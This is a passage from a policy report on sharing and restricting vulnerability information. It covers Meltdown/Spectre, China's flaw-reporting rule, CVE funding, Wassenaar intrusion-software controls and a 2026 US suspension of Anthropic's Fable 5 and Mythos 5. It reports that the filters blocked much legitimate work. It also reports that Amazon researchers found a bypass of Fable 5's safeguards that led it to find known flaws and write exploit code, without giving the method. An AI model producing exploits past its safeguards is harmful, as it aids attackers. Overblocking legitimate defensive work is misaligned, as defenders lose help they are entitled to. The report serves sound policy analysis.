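There is only indirect evidence that these organizations use the flaws they receive in attacks. In 2022 Microsoft reported that Chinese groups were using more zero-days and called this a "likely" result of the rule, but it had less than a year of data. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found signs that the Ministry of State Security was keeping serious flaws out of its own public database so it could use them in attacks. This suggests the ministry was willing to use reported flaws, but it was four years before the rule existed. The ministry also gets at least 1,955 flaws a year from 151 security companies under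 a separate arrangement, which could also explain a rise in Chinese use of zero-days.

CNCERT/CC's database published fewer flaws after the rule took effect and almost none in industrial control systems during 2022. Cary and Del Rosso think the database was probably waiting for fixes, as the rule requires, rather than hoarding flaws. The Record's *Vulnerability laws create 'bug bounties with Chinese characteristics'* went beyond this evidence in saying that the information reaches China's state-sponsored hackers. Organizations that carry out attacks can get the reports, which is reason enough for a vendor to worry, but none of this evidence traces a particular flaw from a report to an attack.

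The rule may also mean that fewer flaw reports reach open-source maintainers and defenders elsewhere. Chinese regulators reportedly punished Alibaba after one of its researchers told the Apache Software Foundation, but not the ministry, about a severe flaw in the logging library Log4j. Duo's *How Security Flaws Became a National Resource in China* recounts that the US Cyber Safety Review Board feared the punishment would deter other researchers from coordinated disclosure.

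Any embargo that includes a company under the rule in effect includes the Chinese state too. Read literally, the rule also covers an American company that does business in China and uses a restricted AI model to find a flaw in its own product. A provider that excludes Chinese organizations from its program can therefore still have members who must report flaws to the ministry.

### The Meltdown and Spectre embargo

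Meltdown and Spectre are flaws in how processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next. An attacker who can run a program on a computer can use the traces of those guesses to read memory that belongs to someone else, including passwords and encryption keys. Cloud companies faced the greatest risk because many of their customers share one machine. Fixing the flaws required changes to processors' built-in code and to operating systems, so dozens of companies had to cooperate.

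Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws, told the chip makers in June 2017. It normally publishes after 90 days, but after consulting the companies it extended the deadline to January 9, 2018. The news reached others in stages:

| When | Who learned |
|---|---|
| June 2017 | Intel, AMD and Arm, which design the processors |
| Later in 2017 | Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and other large customers, including the Chinese firms Alibaba, Lenovo and Huawei |
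| Around late October | Leading developers of the Linux kernel |
| Around December 23 | FreeBSD and related operating systems |
| January 3, 2018 | Smaller cloud firms, the US government and the public |

News of the processor flaws came out six days early, although no member of the embargo is known to have leaked it. Linux developers work in public, so the embargo could hide the reason for the repair but outsiders could still see the repair being made. They noticed that Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, was accepting changes that slowed the system down, which he usually resists, and concluded that something must be badly wrong with the processors.

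Smaller cloud firms had not been able to prepare before that day. Linode's *CPU Vulnerabilities Meltdown Spectre* (2018) told customers that hardware makers had provided incomplete information and that Linode was pooling what it knew with its competitors Scaleway, Packet and OVH. More than 25 such providers joined a shared chat channel, according to Digital Journal. Edge's *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities* (2018) reports on a discussion at the linux.conf.au conference, where Katie McLaughlin of the hosting company Divio described making customers' websites read-only because her company had no complete fix. Jonathan Corbet, who chaired the discussion, worried that early notice gave the largest cloud companies a competitive advantage.

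US-CERT, the Department of Homeland Security's response team, and CERT/CC learned of the Spectre and Meltdown flaws from the public announcement. CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles* reported that senators were alarmed Huawei had known before the department did. Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo* (2018) reported that a House committee asked why health care, manufacturing and energy companies had not been told.

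Intel (2018) told the committee that it had informed only companies that could help protect users, and that it had planned to brief governments before January 9. It considered the risk to industrial control systems low because most of them don't run untrusted programs. Intel argued that telling the systems' operators early would not have produced fixes any sooner and would have made a leak more likely.

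Intel's answer covers the time needed to write a repair but leaves out the time needed to test and install one. Committee chairmen John Thune and Greg Walden wrote in the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018) that late notice raises the risk for companies that have to test patches extensively. A power company can't help Intel write processor code, but with a few weeks' notice it could set up a test system.

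Art Manion of CERT/CC told senators in *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018) that the process was "reasonably successful" because the large vendors cooperated and protected many users at once. But he thought they had worried too much about early disclosure and too little about the people they would surprise. Surprised organizations spent a lot of effort working out what the flaws meant and neglected more urgent problems. Some fixes also did harm. One Windows update stopped certain AMD computers from starting, and another let any user of Windows 7 take complete control of the machine.

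Microsoft and Intel had known for months, so more notice doesn't guarantee a good repair. Corbet blamed secrecy for part of the trouble, since the developers working on Spectre couldn't ask the wider community to review their work. Kees Cook, a Google engineer who worked on the Linux repairs, defended the embargo, pointing out that if the secret had come out in July 2017, everyone would have waited months for a fix. He blamed the choice of whom to notify.

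Manion wanted more organizations to be told about flaws earlier and accepted that this would cause more leaks. He doubted that any single body could coordinate every case, and suggested a more formal network of national response teams. Notice also has to be long enough. He noted that Microsoft's program warned governments five days before planned publication, but Meltdown became public six days ahead of schedule, so a government in that program would have been warned a day too late.

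### The contract behind the CVE list

The CVE list is open to everyone, with no embargo or approved members, but it shows what happens when defenders worldwide rely on a service that one organization can stop paying for. The nonprofit MITRE Corporation runs the list under a contract with CISA, and security scanners, patching tools and public warnings all identify flaws by its numbers.

On April 15, 2025, MITRE disclosed that its contract for the CVE program would lapse the next day. CISA extended it late that night, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). The extension ran for 11 months, and CADE's *CISA extends MITRE's CVE program for 11 months* put the contract's value at $57.8 million.

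Alternatives appeared within a day. The Stack's *CVE Board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis* described a nonprofit meant to take over MITRE's work and a decentralized numbering system from Luxembourg's incident-response center. The EU agency ENISA was developing its own identifiers, and the security company VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers so it could keep assigning them if the system faltered.

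The CVE program's funding became more secure in 2026. In CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026), sources described a new contract and a protected line in CISA's budget, where the program had previously competed for leftover funds. According to the program board's January minutes, there would be "no funding cliff in March". The CVE Foundation then began to reconsider its plans. But MITRE refused to show the contract even to a board member. It also keeps the final say over the program, while the 24-member board mostly advises. Some Europeans remain uneasy, and officials have reportedly discussed changing the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to refer to an ENISA identifier instead of CVE.

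Since then the problem has been the volume of new entries. *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) counted more than 67,000 by mid-September, about 260 a day, and cited a forecast of 96,000 for the year. CISA published a plan that month to improve the records and the program's governance, but *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) found experts skeptical, partly because CISA had not released the metrics it would use to judge progress. In June, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on a proposal to write CISA's role into law through the 2027 defense bill.

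AI developers are also getting a role in the CVE list. Certain organizations, called CVE Numbering Authorities, can assign numbers to flaws themselves. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for August discuss a pilot that brings in "frontier AI researchers" under the existing rules. The minutes don't name the participants. The board asked a small group to examine who may number which flaws, and how to handle duplicates and credit when AI tools find the same flaw several times. A company that finds and numbers thousands of flaws would have more influence over a public record that its competitors and critics use.

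### Embargoes and gated models compared

One lesson of these cases that applies directly to restricted AI models is that a larger group is more likely to leak. If each member has a small, independent chance p of leaking, the chance that at least one of n members leaks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 0.5%, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of a leak would be about 5% with 10 members, 22% with 50 and 63% with 200. Project Glasswing grew from 50 to 200 organizations in two months.

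The formula treats all members alike, although some are more likely to leak than others. Manion could recall only a few leaks by organizations that CERT/CC had notified in tens of thousands of cases over 30 years, so a large group can keep a secret if its members are used to doing so. Microsoft's tiers reflect the same idea, since it kept its program large but reduced what the riskiest members receive. Anthropic's three tiers are similar.

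Restricting AI models also puts outsiders at a disadvantage, as limited sharing of software flaws did. Small cloud firms learned about Meltdown on January 3, 2018, the same day as attackers, while Amazon and Microsoft had been preparing for months. A defender without access to a restricted model is in a similar position when attackers get an open-weight model of comparable strength. But the small cloud firms received the full details of the flaw and any available fixes, whereas the defender still has to search its own software for flaws.

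Gated access to AI models has no deadline like Project Zero's. That deadline slipped by several months, but there was always a date after which the large firms would lose their advantage. With gated access, the provider decides when to open a model to others, and by then members may already have the next one. Only the flaws that Anthropic reports to open-source maintainers come with deadlines.

The two arrangements differ because an embargo shares a fact and a gated model is a continuing service:

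| | Embargo | Gated model |
|---|---|---|
| What members get | Knowledge of a particular flaw | Use of a tool that can find many flaws |
| When their advantage ends | On a set date, or earlier if the secret gets out | When the provider opens access or someone else offers an equal model |
| What an expelled member keeps | Everything it has already learned | Its past findings, but no new searches |
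| What attackers gain from a leak | A fact that nobody can take back | Use of the model until the provider blocks the login, and any findings they copy |

An AI provider has better control over leaks than Microsoft had in 2012. When Microsoft expelled DPTech, the leaked code was already on the internet, whereas Anthropic can cut off a stolen login and stop further searches. This control also makes honest members more dependent on the provider. If Intel had dropped a company from the Meltdown group in December 2017, the company would still have known about Meltdown, but a bank that loses access to Mythos halfway through a search of its payment software can't finish the search with that model.

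MAPP falls between the two. Each notice concerns particular flaws and is useful for only days, but membership continues from month to month and security companies build products around it. Microsoft's 2025 limits, made in July and publicly known in August, are therefore the closest precedent for a provider reducing access for a whole class of defenders. The affected firms could still study each fix after its release, as any outsider can, so the limits only delayed their access to the information.

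The CVE scare was also easier to resolve than the loss of a model would be. Anyone could copy the public records and set up a new numbering system, because assigning numbers takes little computing power. Mythos runs only where Anthropic allows it, and defenders can't reserve a supply of it as VulnCheck did with CVE numbers.

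## What export controls on intrusion software did to defenders

Microsoft and Intel used private agreements to limit what outsiders could learn. Governments have also tried to restrict attack tools by law. In December 2013, 41 countries agreed to control exports of spyware, but the wording of the agreement also covered much of the work defenders do to find and fix flaws. The countries took four years to add exemptions for defenders, and the United States took more than eight to put its own version of the rule into force.

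### The Wassenaar Arrangement and the spyware trade

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries that agree on lists of weapons and "dual-use" goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to put under export controls. These controls require a company to get a government license before it sells a listed product abroad. The group has existed since 1996, and its members include the United States, Japan, Russia, Turkey and almost all EU countries.

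The Wassenaar Arrangement has no legal power over its members, and each one writes the control lists into its own law (Hinck 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*). Members cannot veto each other's exports (Maurer 2016), but all of them must approve any change to the lists. A badly worded entry is therefore hard to correct, even though each government can approve a particular sale on its own.

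The Arab Spring protests exposed how repressive governments had used Western surveillance software against dissidents. Human rights organizations sued a French company over equipment supplied to Libya, and the campaign group Privacy International pressed the British government to restrict such sales. Threatpost named two typical products, Gamma International's FinFisher and Hacking Team's Remote Control System. Police and intelligence agencies used such tools to break into people's devices and monitor their activity.

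In its account of the December 2013 meeting, which IFEX published, Privacy International traced the new controls to separate British and French proposals. The British proposal became the control on "intrusion software". The other control covered systems that monitor traffic on large internet networks, and it caused much less argument.

Rights groups welcomed both. *Recommendations for the Implementation of the 2013 Wassenaar Arrangement Changes* (Anderson, 2014), written with Access Now, Reporters Without Borders and others, called uncontrolled exports of surveillance technology a growing threat to human rights.

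### How a spyware control covered security research

Wassenaar defined intrusion software as software that is designed to avoid detection by monitoring tools or defeat a system's protections, and that either extracts data from a device or changes a program's normal execution so that it runs outside instructions. FinFisher fits this definition, but so do many ordinary exploits, because they make a program run an outsider's instructions and usually have to get past some protection first.

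The members didn't control intrusion software itself. They controlled what people use to make and run it:

- systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software
- technology for developing, producing or using those systems
- technology for developing intrusion software

"Technology" in export law mainly means technical information. In a spyware operation, the operator's console and the knowledge needed to write the program on the victim's phone therefore required a license, but the program itself did not.

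Defenders use the same tools and technology. A penetration tester's toolkit delivers exploits and controls compromised machines, much as a spyware console does. A researcher who shows a vendor how an exploit works may be handing over technology for developing intrusion software. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) point out in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* that the control indirectly covered previously unregulated vulnerabilities and exploits.

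US export law put researchers who reported flaws responsibly at a disadvantage because it doesn't apply to published information. A researcher could post an attack technique online, where criminals could read it, without a license, but might need one to explain the same technique privately to a foreign vendor so that the vendor could fix the flaw before attackers learned of it.

Symantec and FireEye, which sell security software, said the definition could also cover programs that protect a computer by hooking into the system and modifying its code. Just Security doubted that a government could use the wording to regulate tools like FinFisher without also covering vulnerability information and automatic updaters.

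### The American draft of 2015

In May 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, published its draft rule, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*. The draft proposed requiring a license for exports to every destination except Canada and removing nearly all the usual exceptions. It confirmed that the control covered network penetration testing products and "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers".

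BIS planned to look favorably on applications to supply:

- American companies and their subsidiaries in most countries
- commercial partners in close allies
- the governments of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand

BIS would decide other cases individually and would normally refuse to license tools with zero-day capabilities or rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence. Applicants might also have to hand over source code. BIS expected to ease the burden by granting broad licenses, but it wrote that "the impact of this rule is unknown to BIS" and asked companies to describe the effects.

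The draft also covered deemed exports. Under US law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even within the United States. A company with foreign engineers on its security team might therefore have needed licenses before the team could discuss how an exploit worked.

Google (2015) estimated that it would need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of export licenses because the proposed rule could cover its emails, bug trackers, code reviews and even some in-person conversations. Two Google employees argued in TechCentral.ie's *Google critical of proposed security tool export controls* that nobody should need a license to report a bug and get it fixed. They wanted a standing exception for anyone who sends bug information back to the manufacturer.

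BIS received almost 300 comments on the draft. Its later summary in the Federal Register (2021) lists three main objections: the entries were too broad and described the targeted tools inaccurately, the licenses would burden legitimate business, and the control on technology could cripple research. Privacy International supported the controls, but its *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* conceded that the draft lacked strong and clear protections for research. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft.

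### The Tokyo hacking contest

The United States never put the draft into force, so the clearest case of lost research comes from Japan, which had already adopted the 2013 wording. Hewlett-Packard (HP) sponsored Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers win money for breaking into fully updated devices and programs. HP's Zero Day Initiative bought each flaw on the spot and passed the details straight to the affected vendor. In September 2015, HP withdrew from the mobile version planned for Tokyo that November.

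HP blamed its withdrawal as sponsor on the difficulty of getting export and import licenses in real time, according to a statement quoted in SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*. A flaw might pass from a researcher to HP and then to a foreign phone maker within minutes, and each transfer could need a license. Jewel Timpe, who managed threat research at HP, told Threatpost that the company saw no quick and easy way to make these transfers legally.

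The organizer, Dragos Ruiu, said HP's lawyers had spent more than $1 million studying the rules (Goodin, 2015, *Pwn2Own loses HP as its sponsor amid new cyberweapon restrictions*). Timpe wouldn't confirm the figure. The withdrawal also affected defenders directly, because HP had used flaws from the contest to update a product that blocks attacks on its customers' networks. Ruiu planned a smaller contest in its place, and his announcement called the withdrawal the new wording's first real research casualty (Ruiu, 2015, *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*).

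HP still planned to take part in the next contest in Vancouver because Timpe and Ruiu found Canada's rules much clearer than Japan's. Both countries had agreed to the same international text, so part of the damage came from how Japan applied it.

The contest also returned to Tokyo before anyone had changed that text. eWeek's *At Mobile Pwn2Own, $215K Awarded for Android, iPhone Hacks* (2016) reported that the Zero Day Initiative, by then owned by the security company Trend Micro, paid out $215,000 there in October 2016. Trend Micro, which is based in Tokyo, may have found the Japanese rules easier to handle. So the control probably drove away one contest's sponsor and left HP with a large legal bill, but it didn't make such contests impossible. It may have done more harm by discouraging private exchanges, such as a researcher writing to a foreign vendor.

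### The exemptions of 2017

At a January 2016 hearing, members of Congress questioned officials and companies about the control. In March, Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker told industry groups that the United States had proposed removing the controls on technology for developing intrusion software, according to Wiggin and Dana's *United States to Renegotiate Controls on Intrusion Software*. The Washington Tariff & Trade Letter (2016) quoted her warning that she couldn't predict the outcome because all 41 Wassenaar members had to approve any change.

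The American negotiators failed that December, even with technical experts from the security industry on the team. They tried again in 2017 and won three changes:

- The control on systems and software now covered tools for "command and control" of intrusion software, instead of any tool that operates or communicates with it.
- The controls on technology no longer applied to vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.
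- Products that only provide basic software updates were exempt.

Katie Moussouris, a security researcher on the American team, wrote in The Hill that the negotiators had wanted to prevent unintended consequences for internet defenses. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) describes malware researchers' concern that the old wording would hinder them from sharing the control tools of botnets, networks of hijacked computers.

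Hinck was more cautious because the members had kept the broad definition of intrusion software, so a legitimate tool that served neither of the two exempt activities could still be controlled. The exemptions are also narrower than their names suggest. Vulnerability disclosure covers only exchanges meant to get a flaw fixed, with the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix. Two researchers who privately compare techniques for attacking browsers don't qualify, although work they intend to publish may count as fundamental research, which US export rules don't restrict.

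### License Exception ACE

BIS published its new rule in October 2021 and this time received only 12 comments. The rule took effect in March 2022, and BIS revised it that May.

The rule keeps the Wassenaar controls but adds License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports), which lets exporters send the controlled tools and information to most recipients without applying for a license. Eligibility depends mainly on the recipient's location and whether the recipient belongs to a government. "Group D" is the US list of countries that raise national security or weapons proliferation concerns or are under arms embargoes. The terms below come from eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, as in force in August 2026.

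| Recipient | Does ACE apply? |
|---|---|
| Companies and individuals in most countries | Yes |
| Governments outside Group D | Yes |
| Banks, insurers, medical institutions and subsidiaries of American companies, in Group D countries listed for national security or an arms embargo | Yes, for intrusion tools |
| Other private recipients in those countries | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response |
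| Governments in Group D | No, apart from some transfers to police, courts and incident-response teams in a few places such as Israel and Taiwan |
| Anyone in Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria | No |
| Anyone who the exporter knows, or has reason to know, will use the item on systems without the owner's permission | No |

ACE also solved most of the deemed-export problem. An American company can now share an exploit technique with a Chinese engineer in its California office without a license, unless the engineer is acting for the Chinese government or the company has reason to expect misuse.

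The rule is hardest on governments in Group D. The current list, in BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, has 47 countries and territories, including China and Russia but also Armenia, Egypt, Georgia, Jordan, Moldova and Mongolia. "Government" includes state-owned utilities, telephone companies and airports, and a 25% state holding is enough for a company to count. A public hospital in one of these countries can receive a controlled testing tool without a license, but a water company that is one-quarter state-owned cannot.

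The rule restricts tools more than information. An American security firm can tell Moldova's government how an attack on its ministries worked, because the exemption for incident response covers technology regardless of who receives it. The firm needs a license to send the same government a controlled tool, and BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) confirms that this applies even if the tool is for responding to an attack.

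The same guidance shows how quickly a routine exchange can require a license. In its example, an American professional agrees to train the security staff of a corporate partner in a Group D country listed for national security. The training needs no license at first, but it needs one once the partner invites a few government officials and their technical consultants, because the trainer may release controlled tools or information to them.

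Several other provisions limit the damage. Exploits themselves and published tools remain uncontrolled, so a Moldovan agency can download open-source testing software. Many commercial penetration testing products use encryption and fall under older rules with a separate exception. An American tester who runs tools for a foreign client from a server in the United States isn't exporting them.

The size of this burden is disputed. BIS emphasizes that ACE covers most destinations. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) called the exception so dependent on the facts of each case that it would help only a narrow subset of exports. One company feared the rule would discourage work with foreign researchers and bug hunters, because exporters would have to check each person's government ties. In the Federal Register (2022), BIS agreed that some checks would be necessary but kept the requirement,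 since Group D governments could otherwise get the tools through intermediaries.

BIS estimated that the extra paperwork would cost the whole country $2,520 a year, based on 170 more applications taking 29.6 minutes each at $30 an hour. One commenter called this a gross underestimate but offered no figures. The estimate covers only the time spent filling in forms, not lawyers, checks on recipients or abandoned exports. HP's reported legal bill for a single contest was about 400 times as large, though HP was dealing with a version of the control that had no exemptions.

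### The European approach

The EU has had intrusion software on its control list since 2015. In response to continued reports of European companies selling surveillance tools to repressive governments, it rewrote its export law as Regulation 2021/821, which took effect in September 2021. The regulation kept the Wassenaar entries and added a control on unlisted "cyber-surveillance items", which are products specially designed to covertly monitor people through their data and communications.

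An exporter needs a license for such an unlisted item if the authorities warn that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. An exporter that discovers such a use through its own checks must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a license.

This part of the law depends much more on what a product is for and who will use it than on how its code works. A scanner that searches a company's own software for flaws would rarely meet the definition. But the law relies heavily on exporters investigating their customers honestly and on officials knowing enough to warn the exporters.

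### Whether the controls slowed spyware sales

There is little evidence that the controls reduced the spyware trade, and the best of it comes from individual cases. Italy revoked Hacking Team's general export license in 2016, so the company needed separate approval for sales outside the EU. In 2023, prosecutors in Munich charged four former FinFisher managers with selling spyware to Turkey without a license. Officials could hardly have taken either step without a licensing requirement.

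Neither case shows that repressive governments bought less spyware overall. A license requirement stops a sale only if the seller's government objects, and some governments treat sales to a foreign police force as ordinary business. Buyers can also buy from sellers in other countries. Israel isn't a Wassenaar member, although its law adopts the group's controls automatically. In 2016 it considered a stricter definition of intrusion software, and it later substantially loosened its license requirements.

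Ruiu said that Wassenaar "stops the good guys and doesn't do diddly to the bad guys". The claim about the bad guys is too strong, given the Italian and German cases. The claim about the good guys was fair for the 2013 text and the 2015 draft, but much less so after 2017, when the exemptions covered the ordinary reporting of flaws.

The American controls also came late, almost eight years after the international agreement. BIS announced them in *Commerce Tightens Export Controls on Items Used in Surveillance of Private Citizens* (2021). In the meantime, American defenders paid for lawyers and spent years lobbying, while the intended targets faced no American control based on the new entries.

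The harm to defenders outside the favored groups is harder to measure. The 170 expected applications suggest that it is small, but that figure leaves out cases where, for example, an agency in Georgia is never offered training or a tool. These governments can apply for a license through the exporter, download public tools and receive reports of flaws. The controls mainly slow them down, which matters most during an attack.

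### Three tests for a control on defensive tools

The Wassenaar episode suggests three questions to ask about any restriction on a tool that defenders use, including a restricted AI model.

How much a control affects defenders depends partly on how narrowly it defines its target. The 2013 text defined its target by technical function, and defenders' tools share many functions with spyware. The 2017 text was narrower because it focused on command and control, and the EU's newer definition is narrower still because it focuses on covert surveillance of people. AI models are a harder case because one model can write a patch, an exploit and a payroll program. A control on the whole model, such as the US government's order against Anthropic's models in June 2026, affects all those uses. A control on particular requests, like the filters on Anthropic's public models, is narrower in principle, though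 those filters also caught much legitimate work.

In 2015 BIS proposed a draft rule with no exemption for defenders and told them to rely on broad licenses that it intended to issue later. HP's withdrawal from the Tokyo contest, under Japan's version of the control, shows how poorly licenses suit work in which flaws change hands in real time. Under the current American rule, a researcher can read the exemption and report a flaw abroad without asking anyone. Gated access to AI models works more like the 2015 draft, since a defender has to apply first and the provider decides. Faster decisions shorten the wait, but they don't give the defender a right to use the tool.

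One test of a restriction is whether a small actor can comply with it. Business Insider's *Google is furious about proposed changes to US rules on cyberweaponry* reports that Google acknowledged having a team of lawyers to help it. A volunteer who finds a flaw in a foreign company's router has no such team and may decide it is safer not to report it. Anthropic's Defense Access does much better on this test than Red Team Access, because only Defense Access is open to individuals.

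Governments and companies also differ in how they correct a control that fails these tests. Anthropic loosened its filters within months, while the Wassenaar members needed four years to agree on three changes. If a government restricted AI models through a similar agreement, developers could release and replace several generations of models before it fixed a mistake. Anthropic can change its admission rules by editing a help page, but BIS invited public comments on its 2015 draft even though the law didn't require it to, and in 2022 it explained in writing why it rejected some later objections.

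## The 18-day suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, about a day after Amazon's chief executive warned officials about one of them. The order barred only foreign nationals from using them, but Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, including American companies. The suspension lasted 18 days, whereas the Wassenaar members took four years to correct their control on intrusion software.

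### From launch to shutdown

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer filters, to a few Glasswing partners. A company source told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government about the launch several times and officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already tense. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the administration had approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad, to receive Mythos. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecom company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

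Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of Fable 5's filters and told Anthropic. The rest happened within two days (times are Eastern):

- **Thursday, June 11.** Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a White House call about something else. Officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.
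- **Friday, about 1 p.m.** The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to the company's source. An official said that talks had begun early that morning and that Anthropic had refused to pull the model.
- **Friday, 5:21 p.m.** Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.
- **Friday, about 10 p.m.** Both models were offline.

Anthropic sent senior engineers to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse.

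### How a letter to one company became a worldwide ban

BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, can privately send a company what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which tells it that certain exports now need a license. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that an ordinary rule requires. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

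Lutnick's letter required a license before Anthropic could send either model abroad, move it between or within foreign countries, or release it to a foreign person inside the United States. Anthropic could apply for a license through BIS's online portal. Violations carried criminal and civil penalties. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that the requirement would last until BIS replaced or withdrew it.

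The ban on releases inside the country relied on the deemed-export rule, which treats a release to a foreign national as an export to that person's home country. If a Canadian engineer used Mythos 5 in Anthropic's San Francisco office, Anthropic would have exported the model to Canada. The 2015 draft on intrusion software had exempted Canada. The deemed-export rule does not count US citizens or permanent residents as foreign persons, and many permanent residents hold foreign passports, so checking passports would not have been enough. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, let alone immigration status.

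Commerce cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found that the models' capabilities provide a factual basis for concern about such services, but called it unprecedented to base a worldwide license requirement on a regulation about particular countries.

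Lawyers disagreed more about whether using a model over the internet is an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the provider's servers. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS concluded that remote use of cloud software is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The vote suggests that many lawmakers thought BIS lacked that power.

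The government's best argument is that access can reveal the technology indirectly. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, and Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that BIS doesn't count potential access as a release. The deemed-export rule also leaves out compiled programs, although a skilled engineer can reconstruct source code from them with a lot of work.

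In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested another route, treating the model's answers as the controlled item. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled product, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. He thought the order had a plausible legal basis, but he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter restricted the models and did not mention particular answers or the controlled products they might help someone build.

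On June 23, an Anthropic customer sued in federal court in Washington to cancel the order (Stanciuc (2026), in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*). The customer, Legion LegalTech, is a California company that makes software for lawyers and has developers in Canada. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which removed the most urgent reason for a judge to decide whether access to a hosted model is an export.

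### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Officials explained the order mainly through anonymous sources and social media. David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a serious bypass of Fable 5's safeguards and that Anthropic had declined to fix it or withdraw the model. He described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official said Anthropic had known a bypass was possible and launched anyway. Officials also complained that the company had not honored a June 2 executive order that set up voluntary government testing of new models before release.

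The other concern was who already had access to Mythos. The White House said it had first threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier because a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access. A source close to Anthropic replied that Anthropic had cut off the telecom company involved without needing a threat.

Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which led Fable 5 to identify a few minor, already known flaws. The company had never promised that its filters were unbreakable, and wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that perfect resistance is probably impossible for any company at present. It argued that no developer could release a new frontier model if perfect resistance were required.

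Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Less capable ones, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could use a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Katie Moussouris, who had helped negotiate the Wassenaar exemptions for defenders, read Amazon's report before the order. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had used code with publicly known flaws and code they had planted flaws in. In her view, the model had only done what defenders ask of it every day.

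The public evidence therefore supports Anthropic on what the bypass achieved, though nearly all of it comes from Anthropic or from an expert Anthropic showed the report to. It doesn't rule out that someone could have found a worse bypass. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). The government has not published that evaluation. Anthropic says CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

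The bypass is also a poor reason for suspending Mythos 5. Its users were approved partners who already had the abilities that Fable 5's filters were meant to block, so the bypass gave them nothing new. Doubts about Anthropic's partner list better explain why the order included Mythos 5. But the list was built around the earlier Mythos Preview, which Lutnick's letter did not mention, so a partner the government distrusted could in principle have kept using a very capable model.

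### What defenders lost

| Model | Who could use it before June 12 | During the suspension | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Anyone, for three days | No customers | July 1 |
| Mythos 5 | A small number of Glasswing partners, for three days | No customers until June 26 | More than 100 US organizations from June 26, others later |
| Mythos Preview | Glasswing partners | At least some partners | Not affected by the letter |
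| Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other public models | Anyone | Anyone | Not affected |

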